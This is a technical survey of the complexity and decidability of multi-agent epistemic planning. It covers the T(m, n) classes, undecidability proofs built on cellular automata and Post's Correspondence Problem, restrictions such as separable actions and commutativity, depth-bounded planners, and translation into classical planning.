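The limit of |α|ᵈ is often much higher than necessary. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* gives a lower one based on the graph of events, which has an edge from one event to another if any agent has an arrow there. An action never has to occur more often than there are different paths of length d from its actual event, counting shorter paths that reach a dead end. When Anne secretly looks at a coin, her arrow from "Anne sees heads" leads back to the same event, and Bob's leads to "nothing happens", where everyone's arrows stay. A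 path can switch to "nothing happens" at any step or never, so there are d + 1 paths. For a goal of depth 10, this lowers the limit from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 11. The new limit is still higher than necessary here, because a second secret look never adds anything.

Some shapes of the event graph have few paths at any depth. Bolander and colleagues considered single events, which are public announcements of facts, and chains and trees, which describe certain private announcements. In a chain, each event except the last has an edge to just one other event, and only the last may have an edge to itself. A tree may branch, but only its leaves may have edges to themselves. The table gives the complexity of plan existence for each shape when all conditions are propositional.

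| Shape of the event graph | Without postconditions | With postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Chain | NP-complete | open in 2015 |
| Tree | PSPACE-complete | open in 2015 |
| Any graph | PSPACE-complete | decidable, EXPSPACE-hard |

In a tree, every path from the actual event leads towards one of the leaves, so a plan never needs to use an action more times than the action has leaves, whatever the depth of the goal. Plans therefore have polynomial length, but verifying them can still require solving a PSPACE-complete problem. The hardness proof reuses the binary decision tree from the proof that plan verification is PSPACE-hard, and adds a part to the goal that forces the planner to use all the actions.

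A chain has only one path, so a plan never needs to repeat an action. Epistemic states also stay small. After any number of updates, a world that is i arrows away from the actual one must contain the i-th event of every chain, or the last event if the chain is shorter. If the longest chain has L events and there were |W| worlds initially, at most |W| × L worlds are reachable from the actual one. A nondeterministic algorithm can therefore guess a plan and verify it in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

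The problem is NP-hard even if every action is a public announcement of a fact. Bolander and colleagues prove this by translating a propositional formula with m variables into a planning problem. In the initial state, the agent considers m worlds possible, and a different atom is true in each. Announcing that the i-th atom is false deletes the i-th world. The goal is the original formula with each variable replaced by "the agent considers the i-th atom possible". By choosing which announcements to make, the planner chooses which variables are false, so a plan exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For "x₁ or x₂, but not both", announcing that the first atom is false is enough. The agent then considers only the second atom possible, which corresponds to x₁ being false and x₂ true.

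## How much nesting in action conditions makes planning undecidable, 2016 to 2026

Planning is decidable when the conditions in actions mention only facts, and undecidable when they may contain knowledge nested to any depth. The classes T(m, n) fall between these two cases. In April 2026, researchers finished determining which of these classes are decidable. The last open case was T(1, −1), where preconditions have depth at most 1 and actions cannot change facts.

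### Why the 2016 proof needs depth 2

Aucher and Bolander's 2013 proof uses preconditions whose depth grows with the length of the simulated program. In 2016, Charrier and colleagues showed that preconditions of depth 2 suffice for the proof, which makes T(2, −1) undecidable.

The flag that marks the next line of the two-counter machine's program requires depth 2. The flag for line 1 has the same atom as the world for line 1 and differs from it only in having no outgoing arrows. A precondition of depth 1 can test only the atoms of neighbouring worlds, and the world for line 1 always has a neighbour with this atom because it has an arrow to itself. To detect the flag, the precondition has to follow one arrow to it and then check that no arrow leads any further.

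If actions can change facts, an atom can mark the current position instead, and depth 1 is enough to make planning undecidable. Bolander and Andersen's Turing machine tasks from 2011 already belong to T(1, 0).

### A row of cells as a row of worlds

None of these proofs limits the number of actions or atoms a task may need. In *Small Undecidable Problems in Epistemic Planning* (2018), Lê Cong, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber showed that planning remains undecidable even if the actions and goal are fixed and only the initial state varies. They simulated a cellular automaton instead of a Turing or counter machine.

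A cellular automaton is a row of cells that each contain a symbol. At every step all the cells change at once, and each cell's new symbol depends only on the old symbols in that cell and its left and right neighbours. In the automaton Rule 110, the symbols are 0 and 1. A cell becomes 0 if the three old symbols, read from left to right, are 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise it becomes 1. If the first row has a single 1 and the rest are zeros, the next rows successively contain 11, 111 and 1101. The product update is similar because it applies the same local conditions in every world at once.

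The planning task represents each cell by a world, and the links between neighboring worlds alternate between agents a and b, as in the 2011 Turing machine proof. Agent a cannot distinguish each even-numbered world from the one to its right, and b cannot distinguish it from the one to its left. Both relations are equivalence relations. The atom "even" is true in the even-numbered worlds, and for Rule 110 a second atom, "one", is true in worlds whose cell contains 1. The following table shows how a row with a single 1 changes in one step.

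| World | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 (actual) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is "even" true? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Old symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single action computes the whole new row. In world −1, for example, its postcondition for "one" combines three values:

- the left neighbour's symbol is 1 if a considers a world possible where "even" and "one" are both true;
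- the world's own symbol is 1 if "one" is true in it;
- the right neighbour's symbol is 1 if b considers a world possible where "even" and "one" are both true.

Here the three symbols are 0, 0 and 1, so the new symbol is 1. The formulas have to include "even" because each agent also considers world −1 possible, and without this condition the formulas might match the symbol of world −1 itself. In even-numbered worlds, a and b swap roles and the formulas refer to a world where "even" is false.

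The action has seven events. One copies all the worlds except the two ends and computes their new symbols. At each end, three more events replace the last world with three blank ones, so the row grows from 7 worlds to 11, then to 15, and never runs out of space. An end world is easy to recognise because one of the agents considers no even-numbered world possible there. The events' conditions all have depth 1, so the task belongs to T(1, 1).

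Lê Cong and colleagues proved undecidability using an automaton with 18 symbols that can simulate any Turing machine. No algorithm can decide, for every initial row, whether a certain fixed pattern of symbols will ever appear. Five atoms are enough to encode the symbols, and "even" is the sixth atom.

The pattern may appear anywhere in the row, even far from the actual world. If the goal can use common knowledge, it can require that the absence of the pattern is not common knowledge, and one action is enough. Otherwise, the planner needs two more actions, which shift all the symbols one cell left or right, to bring the pattern to the actual world. Planning is therefore undecidable with two S5 agents, three actions, six atoms and a goal that does not use common knowledge.

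In classical planning, fixing the atoms and actions always makes the problem easy. Six atoms have only 64 states, so a programmer could work out in advance which states lead to the goal and store the answers in a table. In the one-action version of the epistemic problem, the planner has no actions to choose between and only has to determine whether repeating the action enough times will produce the pattern.

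Lê Cong and colleagues also allowed infinite initial states, provided that finite automata can describe them. Planning is then undecidable even with only two atoms and one single-event action, and the proof simulates the cellular automaton Rule 110. A single-event action cannot add worlds, so planning with such actions is decidable when the initial state is finite. The simulation therefore needs an unlimited supply of worlds, which can come from either the actions or the initial state.

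### Storing knowledge in atoms

In 2020, Bolander and colleagues found polynomial-time translations from every class T(m, n) into both T(0, 1) and T(1, 0). Each translated task has a plan if and only if the original does.

The translation into T(0, 1) removes knowledge from preconditions. It introduces a new atom for every statement about knowledge in an action and computes these atoms from the inside out before the action takes place. Take Bob's declaration that he is sure Anne doesn't know which side of the coin is up. Its precondition, "Bob knows that Anne does not know whether the coin shows heads", has depth 2. Four actions replace it:

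1. The first records in an atom that the planner has chosen Bob's declaration.
2. The second sets x := "Anne knows that the coin shows heads" and y := "Anne knows that the coin does not show heads".
3. The third sets z := "Bob knows that x and y are both false". This formula has depth 1, because x and y are now ordinary atoms.
4. The fourth is the declaration itself, with the precondition z. It also resets the new atoms.

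Each of the first three actions has a single event that can always occur at its turn, so the action neither adds nor deletes worlds. The new atoms have the right value in every world, including those that are merely possible. An agent who is unsure whether Anne knows something is therefore just as unsure about the atom that stands for Anne knowing it. Further atoms force the planner to carry out the four actions in order, and the new goal requires every sequence that is started to be finished. In general, a task with conditions of depth up to d needs d + 2 actions for each original action.

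The translation into T(1, 0) instead moves knowledge out of postconditions. In the earlier example of T(1, 1), Anne throws a switch with the postcondition lamp := "Bob knows that the coin shows heads". An extra action first stores this value in a new atom x. It has two events: one makes x true in worlds where Bob knows that the coin shows heads, and the other makes x false in all other worlds. Exactly one event applies to each world and no agent can tell the two apart, so the worlds and arrows stay as they were. Since either event may be the actual one, the planner has a version of the action for each. The switch can then use the propositional postcondition lamp := x.

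To translate an arbitrary task into T(1, 0), Bolander and colleagues first translate it into T(0, 1) and then move the remaining statements about knowledge from the postconditions into preconditions. Nesting beyond depth 1 therefore adds no computational power once actions can change facts. Translating a condition about what Anne thinks Bob thinks Carl knows just adds a few actions and atoms to the task.

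The translations also show that T(0, 1) is undecidable, because T(1, 0) is. The classes then form the following lattice, in which each class contains those above it and to its left.

| | Propositional preconditions | Preconditions of depth 1 | Preconditions of depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No postconditions | T(0, −1): PSPACE-complete | T(1, −1): open until 2026 | T(2, −1): undecidable |
| Propositional postconditions | T(0, 0): decidable | T(1, 0): undecidable | T(2, 0): undecidable |
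| Postconditions of depth 1 | T(0, 1): undecidable | T(1, 1): undecidable | T(2, 1): undecidable |

If a class is undecidable, so is every class with greater depths. The translations do not help with T(1, −1), because they write values into new atoms, which requires postconditions. In an October 2023 talk, Bolander still listed this case first among the open questions in epistemic planning.

### Two decidable ingredients that are undecidable together

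Bolander and colleagues studied a class of actions close to the open case. Every action in it either has only propositional conditions or is a public announcement with a precondition of depth at most 1. Planning with the propositional actions alone is decidable. Planning with the announcements alone is also decidable, because they only delete worlds and a finite state has finitely many to delete. Planning with both kinds of action is undecidable.

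The proof translates T(1, 0) into the mixed class. Suppose an action has the precondition "Anne knows that the coin shows heads", and there are two worlds, heads and tails, that Anne cannot tell apart. Three actions replace the original one:

1. A propositional action guesses the truth value of the precondition and stores the guess in a new atom x. It makes two copies of each world, one where x is true and one where x is false, which gives four worlds.
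2. A public announcement states that x is true exactly if Anne knows that the coin shows heads. She doesn't know this in any of the four worlds, so the announcement deletes the two where x is true.
3. A copy of the original action follows, with x as its precondition.

After the announcement, x has the correct value everywhere, as if a postcondition of depth 1 had set it. The propositional action changes the facts, while the announcement tests knowledge.

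The planner must not be able to skip the announcement, but an announcement cannot set an atom to record that it has taken place. Bolander and colleagues therefore add an agent c, who considers extra, flagged worlds possible after the first action. The announcement deletes these worlds. If the planner skips the announcement, the third action changes the flag into a permanent error mark, and the goal requires c to rule out every world with this mark.

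This result limits how a decidable planning language can be extended. The actions in the coordinated attack problem have only propositional conditions, and "I don't know your number" is an announcement of depth 1. A language that allows all actions with propositional conditions and all announcements of depth 1 has an undecidable plan existence problem, although particular tasks in it may still be easy.

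Bolander and colleagues concluded from these results that epistemic planning is hard because it combines states that can grow with events that can depend on what agents know. Propositional actions can make states arbitrarily large but have conditions simple enough for finite automata, while announcements may have complicated conditions but never enlarge a state. Actions in T(1, −1) can both enlarge states and depend on what agents know, which suggested that this class might be undecidable as well. Bolander and colleagues also mentioned hints that the automata method used for T(0, 0) would not work for this class.

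### Building and comparing two strings

Achilleos proved in April 2026 that T(1, −1) is undecidable. The proof was difficult mainly because, without postconditions, an agent who knows a fact can never stop knowing it. Every world she considers possible after an update is a copy of one she considered possible before, with the same atoms true. A test of depth 1 can therefore change only from "she considers this possible" to "she has ruled it out". This makes it hard to simulate a program, which may have to return to the same line many times.

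Achilleos instead used Post's Correspondence Problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. An instance consists of blocks, each with a string of zeros and ones at the top and another at the bottom. The question is whether some non-empty sequence of blocks, with repetitions allowed, has the same string along the top as along the bottom. Take these two blocks:

| Block | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
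| A | 0 | 01 |
| B | 11 | 1 |

The sequence A, B is a solution because the top and bottom both read 011, but B, A is not, since it gives 110 on top and 101 on the bottom. There is no computable limit on the number of blocks in an instance's shortest solution.

The planning task represents the two strings as two paths of worlds. The basic version has one agent and no condition on her arrows. The actual world has an arrow to the starting world of each path, which will be followed by one world for each symbol in the string. Initially the paths contain no symbols, and each starting world has a stock of two worlds behind it, labelled 0 and 1, each with an arrow to itself and to the other.

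The task also needs labels that can change, for example to show which world is currently the last in a path. The values of atoms cannot change without postconditions, so Achilleos uses arrows to special marker worlds as labels. A world counts as the last in its path if it has an arrow to the "end" marker but none to the "stock" marker. Only the stock worlds have arrows to the "stock" marker. An update can leave out an arrow to a marker, and a precondition of depth 1 can test whether the arrow is there.

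### The first stage

The planner has one action per block. No action can write a symbol into a world, so each action copies worlds that already have the right symbols. To add block B, the action copies the stock world labelled 1 twice for the top path and once for the bottom path, and attaches the copies to the end of each path. Other events preserve the stock and attach it behind the new symbols, so the planner can add more blocks later. The same stock world therefore has to satisfy the preconditions of several events, which is how the state grows.

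On each path, the arrow to the "end" marker moves from the old last world to the new one. Paths can grow arbitrarily long, but every precondition tests only the atoms of a world and of the worlds one arrow away.

When the strings are complete, another action, with a single event, starts the second stage and deletes the stock, the "end" marker and a first-stage marker. The actions that add blocks require the agent to consider the first-stage marker possible in the actual world. Once that marker is gone, no action can bring it back, so the planner cannot add more blocks. This one-way behaviour of knowledge is useful here, although it makes programs hard to simulate.

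### The second stage

The planner now has to remove the symbols from the ends of the two paths, using one action for removing 0 and another for removing 1. A plan for the example has six actions:

| Action | Top path | Bottom path | Worlds after contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | empty | empty | 12 |
| add block A | 0 | 01 | 14 |
| add block B | 011 | 011 | 17 |
| start the second stage | 011 | 011 | 10 |
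| remove 1 | 01 | 01 | 8 |
| remove 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| remove 0 | empty | empty | 4 |

The last world of a path is the one with no symbol after it. The action for removing 1 copies all the worlds before it. If the last world has the symbol 1, no event applies to it, so the update deletes it. If it has the symbol 0, or if the path is already empty, a separate event copies it without its arrow to a marker called "not failed". The failure is permanent because later actions copy the failed world without restoring the arrow.

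Suppose the planner adds the blocks in the order B, A and starts the second stage. The paths are then 110 and 101. Removing 0 shortens the top path to 11, but the last world of the bottom path has the symbol 1, so that world stays and loses its arrow to "not failed". If the planner removes 1 first, the top path fails instead. The planner can still apply actions, but none of them can restore the lost arrow.

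The goal requires that both paths be empty and that neither have failed. The planner can reach it only if every removal took the same symbol from the end of both paths and the paths ran out at the same time, so the two strings must have been equal. The planning task therefore has a plan if and only if the blocks have a solution, so plan existence in T(1, −1) is undecidable.

### Which agents the result covers

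The basic version allows arrows that do not correspond to any sensible notion of knowledge, and Achilleos describes it as probably not very realistic. The result also holds for two S5 agents, whose arrows always run in both directions. The construction then adds a separator after every symbol. Agent 1 cannot tell each symbol from the separator after it, and agent 2 cannot tell that separator from the next symbol, so the alternation gives the path a direction. Each world also needs its own copies of the markers, because an agent who could not tell a shared marker from either of two worlds could not tell those worlds from each other.

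The planner must remove the separators too. A solution to the example therefore takes six removals instead of three, and the whole plan has nine actions.

For a single agent, the problem is undecidable unless she has negative introspection, meaning she knows what she does not know. Achilleos gives separate constructions for reflexive and symmetric relations and for reflexive and transitive ones. In the transitive case, the stock comes before the path instead of after it. Otherwise every path world would have direct arrows to everything the stock leads to, and preconditions could hardly distinguish the two.

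With negative introspection, the problem is NP-complete. A contracted state for a single S5 agent has at most one world per valuation, so an action without postconditions can only delete worlds. A plan never needs more actions than the initial state has worlds, and an algorithm can guess such a plan and check it in polynomial time. A similar argument works if the agent's relation is Euclidean but not an equivalence relation. NP-hardness follows from the same translation of propositional formulas used for public announcements of facts.

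### Whether modal depth is the right measure

The classification by modal depth is now complete, and only the classes T(0, −1) and T(0, 0) are decidable. Achilleos concedes that this may seem grim, but suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of a planning task's difficulty.

The puzzle about consecutive numbers supports this view. It belongs to T(1, −1), as do the tasks that encode Post's Correspondence Problem, but each of its announcements either deletes worlds or changes nothing. With six possible pairs of numbers, a shortest plan has at most five announcements, so a program can try every plan up to that length. Modal depth does not distinguish this puzzle from an undecidable problem because it measures only how deeply knowledge operators are nested in the conditions, not whether the actions can make the state grow.

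In a 2023 talk, Bolander listed as an open question whether there are other natural restrictions, including the restrictions on the structure of formulas that the logician Johan van Benthem had suggested. Bolander and colleagues recommended starting from practical applications. In computer security, for example, many actions are private messages, which do not have their own class in the lattice.

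## Restrictions that keep the search space finite

Besides modal depth, researchers have also restricted which events can occur in the same world, how long a plan may be, how agents' knowledge is related, and how deeply the planner reasons. Each restriction excludes some tasks or plans that the general formalism allows.

### Actions that never add worlds

An action is separable if the preconditions of any two of its events contradict each other, so that no two can occur in the same world. Each world therefore produces at most one new world, which means that applying the action can reduce the number of worlds but never increase it.

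Every action with a single event is separable, including public announcements and public changes of facts. Anne looking at the coin while Bob watches is also separable, because "Anne sees heads" and "Anne sees tails" cannot both occur in the same world. The preconditions of separable actions may refer to knowledge nested to any depth.

Bolander and colleagues proved in 2020 that plan existence for separable actions without postconditions is NP-complete. Such actions can only delete worlds or arrows. When Anne looks at the coin, for example, she loses her two arrows between heads and tails, and looking again changes nothing. The planner can leave out any action that deletes nothing, so a plan never needs more actions than the initial state has worlds and arrows. An algorithm can guess a plan of at most this length and check it in polynomial time, because the states never grow. The problem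 is NP-hard even when every action is a public announcement of a fact.

With postconditions, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. It is at least as hard as classical planning, which is the special case with one world and single-event actions. Bolander and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough by using an algorithm that guesses one action at a time and stores only the current state. There are at most exponentially many states of limited size, so a counter that stops the search after that many steps also fits into polynomial memory.

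The comparison with classical planning depends on how the input is written. An epistemic planning task lists every world in its initial state. If Anne and Bob start with 20 hidden coins, the list has 1,048,576 worlds, and the algorithm uses memory polynomial in the length of that list. Conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete because its input can describe the same worlds with a short formula. Separability therefore keeps memory use low only if the initial state has few enough worlds to list.

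### The number puzzle as a shrinking chain

The puzzle about consecutive numbers uses only announcements, so all its actions are separable. For N = 6, the six possible pairs form a chain, which the two announcements shorten if Anne has 2 and Bill has 1:

| Anne's number, Bill's number | 0, 1 | 2, 1 (actual) | 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who confuses this pair with the next one? | Bill | Anne | Bill | Anne | Bill | – |
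| Anne announces that she does not know | deleted | kept | kept | kept | kept | deleted |
| Bill announces that he knows | – | kept | deleted | deleted | kept | – |

The arrows form a chain that alternates between two agents, as in the coordinated attack problem. Every message in that problem lengthens the chain, but here Anne's announcement removes both ends and Bill's removes the middle.

If N = 2, no truthful announcement changes the state. A search finds only the initial state, so it can stop and report that there is no plan.

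The puzzle with N = 6 also has no solution if Bill has 3. The pairs 2, 3 and 4, 3 are mirror images in the middle of the chain, so every announcement true in one is true in the other. A search finds only three states, which have six, four and two worlds, before it runs out of new ones.

### Which actions are not separable

Secret actions, such as Anne's look at the coin, are not separable, because the secret event and "nothing happens" can both occur in the same world.

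Even a fully public action can add worlds if its outcome is uncertain. In an example from Burigana's tutorial *Epistemic Planning: Recent Advancements and Future Directions* (2025), the agents flip a coin to decide where to move a block, and one world becomes two. Everyone will see the result, but the plan has to cover both outcomes.

Separable actions therefore cannot describe private messages, unreliable messengers, or someone putting a coin under a cup without showing which side is up. They also cannot describe the father fetching the present without his daughter noticing.

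Bolander and colleagues point out that separability is stricter than necessary. Two events with compatible preconditions don't make a state grow if no world that satisfies both arises during planning. Whether such a world will arise is hard to check in advance, but a planner can run the same algorithm and stop if a state grows. The complexity results also hold if states may grow up to a fixed polynomial in the size of the initial state. The coordinated attack problem does not meet even this weaker condition, because its chain has no maximum length.

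### Limiting the length of the plan

In the bounded plan existence problem, the input includes a number β, and the question is whether there is a plan of at most β actions. All epistemic actions are allowed, including secret ones and those with deeply nested conditions. Bolander and colleagues proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete if β is written in unary, as a string of β strokes.

The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can guess a plan within the length bound and verify it in polynomial memory. For the hardness proof, Bolander and colleagues use tree-shaped actions without postconditions, for which unrestricted planning is already PSPACE-hard. A plan never needs to use such an action more times than the action has leaves, so every solvable task still has a plan when the bound equals the total number of leaves.

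Writing the bound in unary makes the complexity look lower. A bound of one million takes 20 digits in binary but a million strokes in unary. The algorithm's memory is polynomial in β, so it can be exponential in the length of a binary bound. Bolander and colleagues argue that unary is reasonable because a planner needs enough memory to store the plan it outputs. But with a unary bound, tasks with very long plans can't have compact inputs. The Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, for example, needs a bound of more than a million strokes.

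Bolander and colleagues call it "very promising" that this bounded form of epistemic planning has the same complexity as unbounded classical planning. With the same unary bound, however, classical planning is only NP-complete, so epistemic planning is still harder under equal conditions, assuming NP differs from PSPACE.

A negative answer also rules out only plans of up to β actions. In the coordinated attack task whose goal is for the enemy to capture the messenger, a planner with β = 10 stops after ten messages, but this does not rule out a plan with eleven.

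### Requiring that knowledge commutes

Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, restrict the logic of knowledge instead of the actions. They add the commutativity axiom to S5, which for any two agents i and j states:

KᵢKⱼφ → KⱼKᵢφ

If Anne knows that Bob knows something, Bob must also know that Anne knows it. Burigana and colleagues consider this reasonable for cooperative tasks in which agents can observe each other's actions.

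The axiom makes the order of the knowledge operators irrelevant. In S5, "Anne knows that Anne knows φ" means the same as "Anne knows φ", so repeating an operator adds nothing. With two agents, anything Anne knows that Bob knows is therefore common knowledge. With n agents, one operator per agent is enough to express common knowledge. In a Kripke model, any world reachable by following arrows is then reachable in at most n steps, which rules out the long chains of the coordinated attack problem.

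The first delivered message in that problem already violates the axiom, because general b then knows that a knows about the attack, but a does not know that b knows. The axiom is also violated whenever somebody receives a message and the sender gets no confirmation.

Since an update can turn a state that satisfies the axiom into one that does not, Burigana and colleagues accept a plan only if every state it passes through satisfies the axiom. In the coordinated attack problem, the search stops at once because the only available action leads to a forbidden state. They present this as a correct proof that the generals cannot achieve common knowledge. However, the search would also find no plan if the goal were only for b to know that a will attack, which a single message achieves in ordinary S5. A failed search under the axiom may therefore mean only that every plan passes through a forbidden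 state.

Burigana and colleagues also study two weaker axioms. In the table, ℓ is a number between 2 and n.

| Axiom added to S5 | What it requires | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | KᵢKⱼφ → KⱼKᵢφ | decidable |
| b-commutativity, for b > 1 | (KᵢKⱼ)ᵇφ → (KⱼKᵢ)ᵇφ | decidable for two agents, undecidable for three or more |
| Weak commutativity | ℓ different agents' operators may change places | decidable |

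With b-commutativity, b = 3 permits the first four messages between the generals and forbids the fifth.

### A gap in the decidability proof

The published proof of decidability relies on the false claim that the axiom limits the number of worlds in a contracted state. A state can have arbitrarily many different worlds even if every world is within two steps of every other. Burigana and colleagues claim that two worlds must match completely if they match to depth n + 1. By the counting formula, this would limit a contracted state with two S5 agents and one atom to at most 2³¹ worlds, or about 2.1 billion.

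Suppose Anne and Bob each draw a card from their own deck of cards numbered 1 to m, and see only their own card. The only atom, p, means that Anne's number is no higher than Bob's. There are m² possible worlds, one for each pair of cards. Anne knows that Bob knows φ only if φ is true in all m² worlds, and the same holds with the names swapped, so the axiom is satisfied.

No two of these worlds match, because statements about knowledge can identify every card:

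- Anne has card 1 exactly if she knows p.
- Bob has card 1 exactly if he knows that p is true only if Anne has card 1.
- Anne has card 1 or 2 exactly if she knows that p is false only if Bob has card 1.
- Bob has card 1 or 2 exactly if he knows that p is true only if Anne has card 1 or 2.

The pattern continues to card m, with deeper nesting for each card. With 50,000 cards in each deck, contraction leaves 2.5 billion worlds unmerged, more than the supposed limit.

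A single action can make the decks grow. Suppose a dealer may replace a player's card m with a new card m + 1, and only the player who holds the card notices. The action has four events, depending on whether the dealer replaces Anne's card, Bob's, both or neither. Its preconditions can identify the highest cards without further atoms, because Bob has card m exactly if he knows p, and Anne has it exactly if she knows that if p is true, Bob knows p. The postconditions make p false if only Anne's card changes and true if both change. Afterwards, all (m + 1)² pairs are possible and the axiom still holds. Repeating the action produces infinitely many different states, so a breadth-first search may never stop.

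This example doesn't prove that planning under the axiom is undecidable, since planning with propositional conditions is decidable despite its infinite state space. But the published proof doesn't establish decidability, and the proofs for weak commutativity and for two agents with b-commutativity depend on the same claim. The undecidability result for three or more agents is unaffected because its proof doesn't use that claim.

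Burigana and colleagues also use their theorem to show that planning is decidable in two existing systems, restricted to public and semi-private actions. This conclusion is still correct, because all those actions are separable.

### Storing states only to a limited depth

Bolander, Burigana and Montali limit how deeply the planner reasons about knowledge. The planner chooses a depth b and, after each update, replaces the new state with a smaller one that satisfies the same formulas of depth up to b.

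The simplest way to do this is to merge all worlds that match to depth b, but Bolander and Burigana showed that this often keeps far more worlds than necessary. If a world is d arrows away from the actual one, the truth of a formula of depth b depends on that world only to depth b − d. The planner can therefore delete the world if another world matches it to depth b − d and is no further from the actual world. The planner then redirects the deleted world's incoming arrows to the matching world. Bolander and Burigana call the result a rooted contraction and proved that no smaller state is equivalent to the original to depth b.

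The coordinated attack problem shows how much this can shrink a model. After ten messages, the model is a chain of 12 worlds, numbered from the actual one, and ordinary contraction cannot shorten it. Suppose b = 3.

| Method | Worlds left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contraction | 12 | no two worlds match |
| Merging worlds that match to depth 3 | 9 | worlds 5 to 8 become one |
| Rooted contraction | 3 | worlds 1 to 3 remain |

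Whether a formula of depth 3 is true depends only on worlds within three arrows of the actual world, so worlds 5 to 12 cannot affect it. World 4 is exactly three arrows away, so only its facts matter, and world 2 can replace it because it has the same facts. Rooted contractions use such replacements, and in some families of models they are exponentially smaller than the states obtained by merging worlds.

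A rooted contraction can depend on the names of the worlds, because several worlds may be equally good replacements. Bolander, Burigana and Montali therefore choose each replacement using a description of its facts and arrows. Two states that match to depth b then have identical contractions, so a planner can recognise a state it has visited by checking for an exact copy.

### How actions use up depth

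The planner starts with b equal to the depth of the goal. If it finds no plan, it raises b by 1 and tries again. For each state, it records the depth to which the stored version is reliable. If contraction has lost no information, this depth remains b after the next update. Once information has been lost, an action with conditions of depth d reduces the reliable depth by d. The planner abandons the branch if the reliable depth falls below the depth of the goal.

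For the number puzzle with N = 6, where Anne has 2 and Bill has 1, the goal and the announcements all have depth 1. The planner needs three rounds:

| Initial b | Worlds stored at first | Reliable depth after one announcement | Reliable depth after two announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0, too low | – |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0, too low |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1, enough to check the goal |

The solution therefore appears at b = 3. In general, the planner is guaranteed to find a plan of at most u actions if b is at least c·u + o, where c is the greatest depth of the actions' conditions and o is the depth of the goal. It may find one at a smaller b if contraction loses no information. Any plan it returns is correct because it never checks a condition beyond the reliable depth.

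With a fixed b, the planner can miss plans that require reasoning deeper than b, although it may find a longer plan that stays within the bound. A planner that keeps raising b will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may never stop if none does.

In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) apply a similar limit in the situation calculus, a logic that describes how actions change the world. Each agent can reason about other agents' models of actions only to a fixed depth. Their method converts questions about future states into questions about the initial state without exceeding this depth, which makes planning decidable. Their algorithm also finds a shortest plan.

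### The running time and the benchmark

For a given b, a search that skips repeated states visits at most one state per description of depth b. Bolander, Burigana and Montali use this to show that the search runs in (b + 1)-EXPTIME. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, they give only this upper bound and no longer call the algorithm complete for the class.

If b is fixed, the algorithm is also fixed-parameter tractable in the numbers of agents and atoms, although the counting formula shows that the factor depending on these numbers can be enormous.

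In the preprint, Bolander, Burigana and Montali compared a version of their planner that does not check for repeated states with a breadth-first search that uses ordinary contraction. The planner was consistently faster on several established benchmarks. The two methods usually generated a similar number of states, so the planner was faster mainly because its states were smaller.

They also designed a task called Switches to show where their method works best. An agent has to turn on n switches, each supervised by a different agent. All the others believe nothing has happened. Agents can also tell each other which switches are on, but the goal doesn't require this.

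| Switches | Depth-bounded planner | Ordinary contraction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | no solution within 30 minutes |

The goal contains only facts, so the planner starts with b = 0. It ignores the communication actions, whose conditions have depth 1 or more, and stores each state as a single world. With ordinary contraction, the planner tracks what every supervisor knows and what everyone else wrongly believes.

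At b = 0, however, this is essentially a classical planning task with nine switches and 512 on/off combinations, so three minutes is a long time to solve it. Nine switches can be turned on in 362,880 orders, and a planner that does not recognise repeated states explores each order separately. The preprint describes a version that recognises repeated states but reports no tests of it. For the published paper, Bolander, Burigana and Montali implemented their method in a new planner, DAEDALUS, and report that it performs better than the earlier planner EFP 2.0 on several benchmarks.

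### Growing states and conditions about knowledge

Bolander and colleagues argue that epistemic planning is hard because it combines growing states with conditions that test knowledge. The results for separable actions fit this explanation, since these actions can test knowledge at any depth but never increase the number of worlds.

When an action can do both, worlds can serve as unlimited memory that conditions about knowledge can read. The proofs that simulate Turing machines and counter machines all use this combination. Achilleos proved that it is enough for undecidability even in T(1, −1).

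Restricting one factor does not necessarily make planning easy. T(0, 0) is EXPSPACE-hard, and planning with separable actions that change facts is PSPACE-complete. Planning with both factors present is still decidable when the length of the plan is bounded, because a fixed number of actions can add only a limited number of worlds.

If Anne secretly tells Carl that the coin shows heads, her action can add worlds, but its precondition is only a fact about the coin. A public announcement that she does not know Bill's number has a precondition about her knowledge and adds no worlds. If she secretly tells Carl that she does not know Bill's number, her action has a precondition about knowledge and can also add worlds. Planning is undecidable in a language that allows all such actions.

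## Translating epistemic planning into classical planning

A program can translate an epistemic planning task into a classical one so that the planner does not have to search epistemic states. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a fragment of DEL that a classical planning language can encode, translate the task, and run an existing planner on the result. The search can then use the heuristics and compact states of classical planning. Because classical planning is decidable and epistemic planning is not, each method has to leave out some beliefs or actions.

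### One atom for each belief

Muise, Belle and colleagues (2015), in *Planning Over Multi-Agent Epistemic States*, represent each belief that an agent might hold as a separate atom. They allow only belief literals, which are facts or their negations preceded by at most d operators, where d is a chosen depth limit. Each operator is either "agent i believes that" or "agent i considers it possible that". For example, "Anne believes that Bob considers it possible that the coin shows tails" is a belief literal of depth 2. A state lists the belief literals that the planning agent accepts.

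With p atoms, there are 2p belief literals of depth 0. Each further level puts one of 2a operators in front, where a is the number of agents, so the total is

2p · (1 + 2a + (2a)² + … + (2a)ᵈ).

For one coin and two agents, the formula gives 2 literals at depth 0, 10 up to depth 1 and 42 up to depth 2. It counts repetitions such as "Anne believes that Anne believes p", which means the same as "Anne believes p". Without repetitions, there are 26 literals up to depth 2. The atom counts that Muise and colleagues report match the formula with repetitions.

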